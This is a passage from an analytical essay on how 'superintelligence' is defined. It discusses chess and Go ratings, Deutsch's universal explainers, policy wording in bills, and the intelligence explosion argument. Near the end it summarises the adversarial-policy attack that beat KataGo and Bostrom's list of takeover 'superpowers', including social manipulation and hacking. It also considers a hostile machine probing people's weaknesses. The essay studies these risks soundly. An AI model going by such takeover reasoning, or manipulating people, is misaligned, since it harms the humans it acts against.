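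Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Over the past thirty years, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains accounts for this, whether or not anyone can say what it is. They recommend using "intelligence" as a label for an observed phenomenon that we don't yet understand well. They add that a forest fire burns people who know nothing about combustion, and that a machine that covered the earth with its infrastructure would kill us however we defined intelligence.

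The fire comparison is fair as far as danger goes, but people who knew no chemistry had seen fires, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. Temperature may be a closer comparison. Before physicists knew what heat was, people could tell that boiling water was hotter than snow, and could understand the idea of something colder than any snow. But they couldn't have known that there is a lowest possible temperature, about −273 °C, because establishing that took a theory of heat. Likewise, clear cases and comparisons are enough to make sense of "a much better chemist than any human", but they don't tell us how much better a chemist could get. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Deutsch put the point more strongly to the investor Naval Ravikant and his co-host Brett Hall: "You can't prove something about something that you can't define."

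Pinker complains that "smarter than humans in every way" is circular until someone explains "smarter". The same complaint applies to Bostrom's 1998 definition, which relies on the words "much smarter than". Strictly speaking, though, Bostrom's definition isn't circular, just as "a building much taller than most" is a good definition of a skyscraper for anyone who knows what "taller" means. His definition is empty only if we have no independent way to tell which of two minds is smarter.

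One way to test a claim about superintelligence is to replace "intelligence" or "smart" with what the word stands for, as Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* does. "It will design better drugs than any chemist" uses neither word, so it stays the same. "It will be smarter than us in every way" becomes "it will beat us at every task on this list", which makes sense once there is a list. "It will be a thousand times smarter" fails the test because intelligence has no agreed unit, unless the speaker means a thousand times faster. "It will cure ageing because it will be so smart" becomes "it will solve this problem because it will be so good at solving problems", which explains nothing.

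Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use "intelligence" in ways that meet the requirements of the prefix "super". They apply the word to the capabilities of predicting and steering the world, not to the internal processes behind them, so they can say clearly what it would mean for a machine to outdo every human scientist. Whether such a machine could also cure ageing is a separate question that depends on facts about ageing.

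### Room above the human level

A competent player never loses at noughts and crosses, so nobody can be a super-player in the sense of beating competent players. But some perfect players do better than others against people who make mistakes, so the limit on results against perfect opponents doesn't apply to results against weaker ones. Every opening move is safe for the first player, but after a corner opening only one of the eight possible replies (the centre) avoids a forced loss, while after a centre opening four do. The corner is therefore the better choice against a child who moves at random.

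Chess also has a ceiling, since it is a finite game and some way of playing it must be the best possible, but people are a long way below it. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with an Elo rating of 2804, and his two closest rivals were 12 points behind. In May, the top program on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, was Stockfish 17.1, with 3792. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the Elo system predicts that the stronger player will take this share of the points:

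$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For a gap of 988 points, $E$ is about 0.997. Carlsen could expect roughly one draw in 150 games and no wins.

The 988-point gap is unreliable because the two lists have no players in common and a rating describes results only within its own pool. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), Stockfish 18 was rated 3829 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another. But even if the gap were 500 rating points smaller, Carlsen would score only about six points in a hundred games.

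Chess programs may be getting close to the ceiling of perfect play. On the CCRL rating list, 45.9 per cent of all games were draws, but Stockfish 17.1 drew 74.8 per cent of its games, even though its opponents were rated 76 points lower on average. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and if they are right, we would expect many draws among the strongest programs. A perfect player that scored 60 per cent against Stockfish would be rated only about 70 points higher. So the programs may have little room left to improve, though they are already far better than humans. "Super" requires only that performance well above that of the best humans is possible, whether or not there is a ceiling.

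Legg and Hutter's measure of goal-reaching also has a maximum, AIXI's score, but nobody can calculate how far below it people are. Real machines face physical limits too. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye cites the Margolus–Levitin bound on how many operations a computer can perform per second with a given amount of energy, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a given space. For a kilogram of matter, the Margolus–Levitin bound is about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second, whereas a common estimate for the human brain is about $10^{15}$. Physics therefore leaves enormous room for more computation, but there may not be as much room for more skill. In noughts and crosses, for example, extra computation can't improve on perfect play. Raye also argues that no computer could be the best in every respect, because designers have to trade size, speed and memory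 against each other.

Chollet's measure rewards learning from little information, but a learner needs some minimum amount. The person in the earlier example, who started with a tenth of the solution and got three tenths from practice, scored 1.5. A machine that started with the same tenth but needed only a third of the practice would score $0.8/(0.1 + 0.1) = 4$. If it needed no practice, it would score $0.9/0.1 = 9$. That is the highest possible score for a learner with that much built-in knowledge, so on this task the best such machine would be six times as intelligent as the person.

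For many tasks, intelligence can't make up for missing evidence. No learner, however clever, can work out a stranger's telephone number from the first three digits. Yudkowsky once wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Perhaps it would, but countless other laws would fit three frames equally well, so it would need more evidence to find out which one was true.

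### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*).

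*Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, compares the three forms of superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. Extra speed helps with almost any mental work, but extra minds help only if the work divides into parts. Suppose a proof takes one mathematician 100 hours, and 40 of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before. A hundred mathematicians who split the other 60 hours perfectly still need $40 + 60/100 = 40.6$ hours, while one mathematician who thinks a hundred times faster needs one hour.

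The collective form is a change from Bostrom's 1998 definition, which excluded groups. Today's scientific community doesn't qualify, because it is a current cognitive system, but a far larger or better organised one might. It is doubtful that size alone would be enough. One member of the reading group, PhilGoetz, estimated from lists of important discoveries that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, which would mean total output hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one who had worked on graphene said each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last. If they are right, a collective of a million machine scientists would run into the same difficulty, but sooner.

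Greater speed and greater numbers are differences of degree, and we know roughly what they would mean. The quality form is harder to define. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it were no faster than us at the work we can do. Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all accomplish the same things.

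### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch denies that any mind could be above ours in the way that ours are above animals'. He gave his reasons in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* and, at more length, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory", as Deutsch wrote in an essay that the Oxford Martin School carries on its website.
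2. The human brain is a general-purpose computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
3. People can add speed and memory. Whatever technology lets a machine think faster could do the same for a brain. If another mind had special hardware for love or for mathematical insight, an artificial part that sent the same signals would give us that ability too.
4. The world is explicable, and people can create explanations. To say that some of it makes sense only to superior beings, with no remedy for the rest of us, is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".
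5. So an AGI or an alien could understand nothing that people couldn't.

In the book, Deutsch argues against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. He answers with a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The relevant passages are in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book.

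Suppose a theory would take a person ten thousand years to understand, while a mind a thousand times faster would need ten years. In Deutsch's sense, both can understand it, but the person would die long before finishing. A longer life might not help if the person forgot the early parts of the theory before reaching the later ones. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's view to the claim that all general-purpose computers are equally capable, even though old computers can do less in practice than new ones.

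Deutsch acknowledges these limits. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he regards this as a hardware limit that we can fix by adding more. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. If Deutsch is right that we could, a person with a million times the usual speed and memory would far exceed the rest of us. That person would be a superintelligence by most definitions, because these compare a mind with humans as they are now. The possibility of upgrading people is therefore a reason to think that superintelligence is possible.

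Deutsch's use of "can" is also very generous. Patel mentioned that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked if they could have devised the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a problem so common could not be in the hardware. He said these people lack certain knowledge and could acquire it if they wanted it enough. He compared them to Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch thought that something nobody has measured, such as how adults respond to a child's appearance, might explain the similarity.

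Whoever is right about the twins, we can't infer anything about what Hall will ever say in Mandarin from the sense in which he can speak it. Bostrom and Deutsch could both be right, because Bostrom's quality superintelligence does what humans can't do in practice, while Deutsch's argument is about what they can do in principle.

The argument has a gap even as a claim about what is possible in principle, because running a program isn't the same as understanding what it does. One participant in the online discussion said that, with an endless notebook and enough time, he could calculate a certain astronomically large number by hand and still not understand the result. Another imagined teaching his kindergarten self the operations of Boolean logic, which the child could carry out with no idea what they were for. A third replied, correctly, that Deutsch doesn't equate computing with explaining.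 But then the result about computers in Deutsch's first premise can't show that people can explain everything.

Deutsch told Patel that it would probably be possible, though highly immoral, to rewire an ape's brain to run a human mind, since it has enough memory. If so, an ape and a physicist differ mainly in their programs. Two brains that could run the same programs can therefore differ so much that one understands quantum theory and the other never will, and nothing in this comparison rules out a program as far beyond ours. Deutsch's answer, which he offers as a guess, is that humans have made a "jump to universality" and there is no further jump to make. In his book he allows that there could be other levels, but says he knows of no plausible argument for them.

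The charge of supernaturalism doesn't complete Deutsch's argument. Ten million years ago, no animal on earth could have understood quantum theory, yet the theory involves nothing supernatural. Deutsch would say that those animals couldn't create explanations and we can. That may be the only difference in kind between minds, but he has to show that it is.

Deutsch's claim also covers fewer machines than it seems to, because by an AGI he means a person, who has ideas and chooses what to care about. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Stockfish chooses no motivations and explains nothing, yet it beats every human at chess. A machine that outperformed humans in this way in nearly every domain would satisfy Bostrom's 2014 definition even if Deutsch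 were right about explanations.

### Better equipment or more intelligence

According to a recent argument close to Deutsch's, "super" describes a machine's equipment and not its intelligence, so we should speak of "super-equipped intelligence" instead. Researchers explain why machines will surpass us by citing faster processors, larger memories and copies that share what they learn. These add capacity without adding a new kind of ability, just as a crane does the same thing as a person lifting a load, only with heavier loads. On this view, there are exactly eight basic ways for a system to cope with missing information, scarce resources or conflicting demands. A mind that already used all eight as well as possible could get faster and handle more, but it could not discover another way.

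Having better equipment is different from being more intelligent. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* points out that if Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve many more goals but wouldn't be any more intelligent. Muehlhauser therefore suggests measuring intelligence by dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. By that standard, a machine that uses a thousand times a person's resources to achieve a thousand times as much is only as intelligent as the person. Many of the machines that people call superintelligent might not qualify, because they use so many resources.

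But speed and memory are part of intelligence, rather than outside resources like money. Hendrycks and colleagues include both in their ten components of human intelligence, and we would call a woman who could hold a hundred ideas in mind at once brilliant rather than well equipped. Machines can also improve without better hardware. CCRL adjusts its time limits so that programs get about the same amount of computing time on any machine. On its May list, a program called Reckless was rated 3766 and GNU Chess 5.60 was rated 2834, and neither used extra processors. The gap of 932 points, nearly as large as the one between Stockfish and Carlsen, comes from better software.

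A defender of the "super-equipped" view could reply that Reckless does the same kind of thing as GNU Chess, only better. But a list of eight operations that covers every possible mind probably covers a mouse's too. If a mouse and Einstein think using the same eight operations, a superintelligence could be as far above Einstein as he was above the mouse without having a ninth operation.

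## How many abilities a superintelligence must have

The chess engine Reckless plays far better than any person, yet few people would call it a superintelligence, because it can't do anything else. Definitions now in use differ on how much else a machine must be able to do. Some require superhuman ability in a single domain, while others require it in most, virtually all or all domains.

### One domain

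In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom points out that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, and that calculators are better at arithmetic. If one superhuman ability were enough for superintelligence, both would qualify. Bostrom expects software to overtake people at more and more specific tasks, but he thinks the deeper problems arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to "substitute for humans across the board".

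Companies use the word more freely. Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) describes a system that worked through 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would. Its best version got 85.5 per cent of the diagnoses right, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 per cent. The doctors couldn't consult colleagues or books, so the real gap is probably smaller. "Medical superintelligence" still has a fairly clear meaning, close to what Bostrom called a domain-specific superintelligence in 2003. But medicine involves many tasks, and someone who is excellent at diagnosing from written notes may be bad at examining a frightened child.

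In "Personal Superintelligence", a 2025 essay by Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, "personal" refers to the people the machine would serve, not to its range of abilities. Zuckerberg wants an AI that helps each user pursue their own goals, and he contrasts this with a central system that automates all valuable work. An assistant could help people in this way without surpassing anyone at any task.

President Donald Trump went further in September 2026, saying he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under that usage, even a spam filter is a superintelligence, so the word no longer implies any standard of ability.

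### Savant systems

Chatbots have a wider range of abilities than single-purpose machines like Reckless, but they don't surpass people at everything. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, counts them as general intelligences because they combine material from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses do. They can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet, but they also make up facts, tend to agree with whatever the user believes, and sometimes behave erratically in ways that few adults do.

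Schneider calls a machine with this mixture of extreme abilities and significant deficits a "savant system". Her broader term, "hyperintelligence", covers both savant systems and superintelligences, so she can say that hyperintelligence already exists. She needs the broader term because she argues that people and AI services are joining into one or more "global brains". A worldwide network could greatly influence its users even if it still made silly mistakes.

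She writes, citing Bostrom, that a superintelligence outsmarts humans "in every way possible", although he required this only in "virtually all" domains. Taken literally, her wording would exclude a machine that was slightly worse than people at one trivial task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use a less strict test, under which a machine stops being a savant once it has no significant deficits compared with humans.

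Schneider thinks developers don't need to build an AGI before a superintelligence. On what she calls the standard view, they will build an AGI first, and it will then improve itself into a superintelligence. She defines a "strict AGI" as a machine whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from a normal person's. Chatbots already exceed people in some ways, so to turn one into a strict AGI, its developers would have to fix its weaknesses and also make it worse at what it does best, which no company would do just to satisfy a definition.

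Suppose a person scores 5 out of 10 for both mathematics and planning, and a machine scores 9 for mathematics and 2 for planning. If the machine's planning gradually improves to 9, it never scores 5 for both, so it is never a strict AGI, and anybody waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning will never get one. But at some point it scores 9 for mathematics and 5 for planning, which makes it at least as good as the person at both. It would then count as AGI under many definitions, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Schneider is therefore right about humanlike AGI, but a machine that improves gradually must still match people at every ability before it can far exceed them at all of them.

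Schneider also writes that a savant system could become a superintelligence without ever being a strict AGI. It would have to stop being a savant, since a superintelligence in her sense has no deficits. She isn't sure that any AI will become one, and suggests that machines may remain worse than us at reasoning about consciousness or emotions.

Others make generality a condition. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies "across any domain of tasks", given enough time and information, and deliberately excludes narrow specialists. A machine that far surpassed everyone at 99 jobs out of 100 but could never learn the hundredth would probably be a superintelligence by Bostrom's 2014 definition. Schneider would class it as a savant system, assuming the hundredth job matters. By Bakshi's definition it lacks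 general intelligence, so it couldn't be a superintelligence if superintelligence has to be general.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

The "any domain" standard is so demanding that people may not meet it either. LeCun has long held that they don't. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". His team at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI.

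He used chess as his main example in the December 2025 podcast where he denied that general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder, he said that "we suck" at it because we lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. So the tasks people find hard are a poor guide to what is hard in general.

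Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Besides distinguishing general from universal intelligence, Hassabis answered the chess example. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, he argued, but people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and Hassabis drew on different facts about chess, both of them true. LeCun referred to how well people perform with their unaided brains, and Hassabis to how many new activities people can take up and what tools they can make for them. People can't search millions of positions in their heads, but they have written programs that can.

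Two months later Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied in the paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence. They separate two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as plan, move about, and understand what they see. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They think both reasons are circular, because both measure generality by a list of human activities and then find that humans do well on it. They also deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because they think people have neither.

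The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who thinks the human range is the whole range of possible tasks, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence. If LeCun is right that human abilities are a limited and rather peculiar set, then a machine has to surpass us at only a limited set of tasks. Hassabis's view makes the standard harder to meet, because people who can learn almost anything will keep adding new tasks to that set. A machine might surpass everyone at every existing game and then lose at one that somebody invents next year. To stay ahead, it would have to learn new domains at least as well as people do.

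Goldfeder and colleagues include this difference in their classification of definitions. They ask whether a machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and they distinguish four ranges of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Their own definition requires a machine to be able to learn anything important. LeCun has continued to emphasize learning. In 2026, The Decoder reported him as saying that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

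### Domains of interest

Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" is close to the second of those ranges, anything important. The domains must be ones that interest people, though different people are interested in different things. If they were domains that interest the machine, Stockfish would count as a superintelligence, because chess is the only thing it could be interested in.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that choosing the domains requires a value judgement. They describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, like health, because calling someone intelligent both describes and evaluates them. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" gives less importance to other work, such as looking after one's own sick parent. The scheme by Morris and colleagues omits physical tasks, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. Apple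 co-founder Steve Wozniak, by contrast, proposed a physical test in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. A machine could fail this test even if it were better at mathematics than any human in history.

We may also choose criteria that favor us. Klotz (2026) complains in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that humans judge the success of species by technology and culture, which we happen to be good at. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our species has existed. This is a good objection against the claim that general intelligence is the best thing a species can have, but a weaker one against definitions of superintelligence, which compare machines with people and don't have to rank every form of life.

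The right list of abilities depends on what one wants to know. An employer who wonders whether a machine could replace the staff will care about paid work, perhaps including physical tasks such as making coffee. A government that fears losing control will care about hacking, persuasion and weapons design. The same machine can be superintelligent by one list and not by the other without contradiction, as long as everyone says which list they are using.

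Anyone listing the abilities a superintelligence must have also has to decide how to treat tasks that people can't do. Nobody can read a million pages in an hour, so a machine that does it badly still beats every human. A list with many such tasks would make almost any computer look superhuman, but a list limited to what humans can do would leave out some of the abilities that make machines useful or dangerous.

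Even people who agree about what matters can divide it up differently. Suppose a machine far exceeds people in 19 domains out of 20 and is hopeless at manual work. It succeeds in 95 per cent of domains, which sounds like "virtually all". Now somebody splits manual work into ten trades, such as plumbing, carpentry and cookery. The machine now succeeds in 19 domains out of 29, or 66 per cent, which is only "most". In general, if there are $n$ domains and someone splits the only failure into $m$ parts, the share of successes is

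$$\frac{n-1}{n-1+m}$$

Splitting a strength into several domains raises the score instead. A machine that succeeds in 15 of 20 domains scores 75 per cent. If mathematics is one of its successes, that entry could be replaced with the 63 top-level subjects in the classification that mathematicians use for their papers. The machine would then succeed in 77 of 82 domains, or 94 per cent, with no change in its abilities.

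One remedy is to give each original domain a fixed weight and split that weight among its parts. Each of the ten trades then counts for a tenth of one domain, and the first machine stays at 95 per cent however finely manual work is divided. But someone still has to choose the weight of each original domain. The problem disappears only if a machine outperforms people in every part of every domain.

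"Virtually" raises a similar question about exceptions. It makes more sense to judge them by their importance than by their number. A numerical reading would allow perhaps two failures in a hundred, whatever they were. Being unable to beat a competent player at noughts and crosses wouldn't matter, but being unable to form long-term memories would spoil any job that takes weeks, even though many lists would count it as one failure. The importance of a missing ability depends on whether other abilities rely on it and whether people could use the gap to outdo or stop the machine. "Virtually all" would then permit many trivial exceptions but perhaps not even one serious one.

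### Wording in campaigns and bills

These differences have started to matter in politics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Its introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

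The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a weaker definition of superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". On a list of 100 tasks, "most" could mean 51 and "essentially all" perhaps 98. The release also drops "significantly", so a narrow lead would be enough. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories opposed AI "vastly more capable than humans", which specifies a large margin but not the range of tasks. People who support the same prohibition may therefore have quite different machines in mind.

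A bill in the United States Congress uses a lower threshold but adds other conditions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. To count as "artificial superintelligence" under the bill, an AI must have all of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

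- It can work on its own for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The last condition makes danger part of the definition. A machine that surpassed every human at everything but couldn't alter itself would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not by the two senators'. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the institute's statement, similarly said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. That may be true of any mind far above ours, but it doesn't follow from the institute's definition, which is only about performance.

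The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would go beyond testing. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, so the bill's exact scope matters. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, says an AI qualifies if it can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", regardless of how many other things it can do.

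News reports described the first test differently. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also used "exceeds". MeriTalk used "surpass" in one paragraph and "match or exceed" in the next. Only "match or exceed" would ban a machine exactly as good as people.

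| Wording | Standard | Range | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Hardin | Outperform all humans | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| U.S. Senate | Match or exceed humans | Most domains or tasks | Autonomy, and possible self-modification that escapes control |
| Sanders and Casar, first test | Match or exceed humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | None |
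| Sanders and Casar, second test | None | None | Able to disempower humanity |

Suppose a machine equals the best human at 60 out of 100 cognitive tasks, is worse than most people at the other 40, and can't modify itself. It passes Sanders and Casar's first test, since 60 tasks are surely a broad range. It covers "most" tasks, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires, but fails the bill's condition about self-modification. It also fails the press release's test, because it doesn't outperform the best humans. If it improved until it beat everybody at those 60 tasks, it would pass the press release's test but still fail the one in the statement the release announced.

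Academic definitions can loosen in the same way. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, says that his definition of an intelligent machine mirrors Good's. Good's machine must far surpass "all" human intellectual activities, while Fox's only has to match "many, if not all" of them. This isn't a mistake, because Fox is defining intelligence and not ultraintelligence, but a reader who treated the two definitions as equivalent would badly underestimate how much Good required.

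### Mathematics and forecasting in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how strongly waves can concentrate and had been open since 1991. OpenAI (2026) published the proof and a version in the proof-checking language Lean in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which human mathematicians had proved only up to three dimensions. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

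The local smoothing proof is strong evidence of superhuman ability, because many excellent mathematicians had worked on the problem and none had solved it. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about machines alone, because people and AI share the credit. Neither proof shows that AI is better than mathematicians at everything they do, which includes choosing problems and teaching students. But mathematics is the strongest candidate for an intellectual domain in which machines now "greatly exceed" human performance.

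In forecasting, by contrast, machines have caught up with some of the best humans but did not surpass them on the questions tested. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, they had led by about 20 points.

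An imperfect score doesn't always show that a machine is weaker than people. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly answers 74.2 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many academic subjects. The questions come from specialists in so many fields that no single person could answer most of them. This score may therefore count as superhuman under a definition that compares machines with individuals, but not under one that compares them with all of humanity's experts together.

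Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, current AI clearly falls short, because a tie with professional forecasters isn't significantly outperforming all humans. But it might already qualify under the sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, where "match or exceed" doesn't specify which humans. The leading models can prove theorems, write software and answer questions on law or medicine at a level that few people reach, so a court could reasonably find that they already perform at a human level "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The sponsors probably didn't intend this, because their bill would only pause the development of advanced AI but permanently ban superintelligence, and the two measures would hardly differ if the most advanced models already counted as superintelligences.

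### How superhuman Go programs lost

A machine can also have gaps inside a domain it seems to have mastered. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than the best professionals. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

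The adversary played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones, although a human player would usually have seen it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the games and learned the trick. Without computer help, he then won more than nine games in ten against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

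Repairs helped less than one might expect. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new adversary to try to get round each one.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from these attacks to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Training KataGo and its attacker against each other over several rounds | 81% |
| Using a different kind of neural network | 78% |

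The defended programs had become much better at resisting the attacks they trained against, but variations on the same idea still beat them.

Whether KataGo is superhuman at Go depends on the definition. It is superhuman against every opponent who plays normally, but a definition that requires a machine to outperform "all humans" would exclude it once one amateur could beat it regularly. If the domain is split, KataGo is superhuman at ordinary Go and subhuman at games with rings of stones. A benchmark that averages over typical games would not reveal this weakness, because such positions rarely come up unless a player aims for them.

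A definition that allows a few exceptions in "virtually all domains" may be too generous for predicting who would win a conflict, because the weaker side can pick the domain where the machine is worst. But the researchers found KataGo's weakness by letting their adversary play a huge number of games against a copy that never changed. People facing a hostile superintelligence might get no practice games, and the machine might meanwhile be looking for their weaknesses.

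### The abilities an intelligence explosion needs

Chalmers showed with his version of the argument that Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require superiority in virtually all domains. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) noticed that most domains are also irrelevant to Bostrom's own argument. Benthall writes that the only "domains of interest" necessary and sufficient for an explosion are those that concern improving intelligence itself.

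Benthall wanted to show that the risk was smaller than Bostrom feared. If an explosion depends on a few well-defined tasks, researchers can examine those tasks and see how hard they are to improve. He started from Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$O$ is "optimisation power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose a machine starts with $I = 1$ and supplies all the effort itself, so that $O = I$. If $R$ stays at 1, growth is exponential, and $I$ reaches about 148 after five units of time. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that $R$ also equals $I$, then $O$ and $R$ cancel out and intelligence grows by 1 per unit of time, reaching only 6 after the same five units.

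To find out which case is more realistic, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considers part of improving at anything. A machine can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get better evidence. Benthall concludes that a machine can't make itself much better at prediction just by rewriting its own software.

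Benthall's analysis gives a reason to doubt that an isolated program could undergo an intelligence explosion. It applies less to a machine that can buy processors, design new ones or run experiments, and he calls his arguments "not a decisive argument against" an explosion. How quickly recalcitrance rises for such a machine depends on its surroundings, and he leaves that question open.

His observation about domains also supports a conclusion he didn't draw, that a dangerous machine could have very large gaps in its abilities. Skill at designing AI wouldn't be enough, since a machine that could do nothing else would have no obvious way to harm anyone. But Bostrom lists only six "superpowers" that would help a machine take over: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. If there were 100 equally weighted domains, a machine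 with only these six abilities would succeed in 6 per cent of them, far short of "virtually all". People would still be better at the other 94, but this would protect them only if they could find a weakness that mattered, as Pelrine did with KataGo, and use it before the machine repaired it.

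## Whether the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses

A machine with all six of Bostrom's superpowers would be a threat only if it had some reason to use them against people. The usual argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity therefore combines a claim about ability with a claim about goals. Müller and Cannon reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
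2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

The first premise goes back to Good's intelligence explosion, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both are true if read charitably, but they object that "intelligence" has to mean something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

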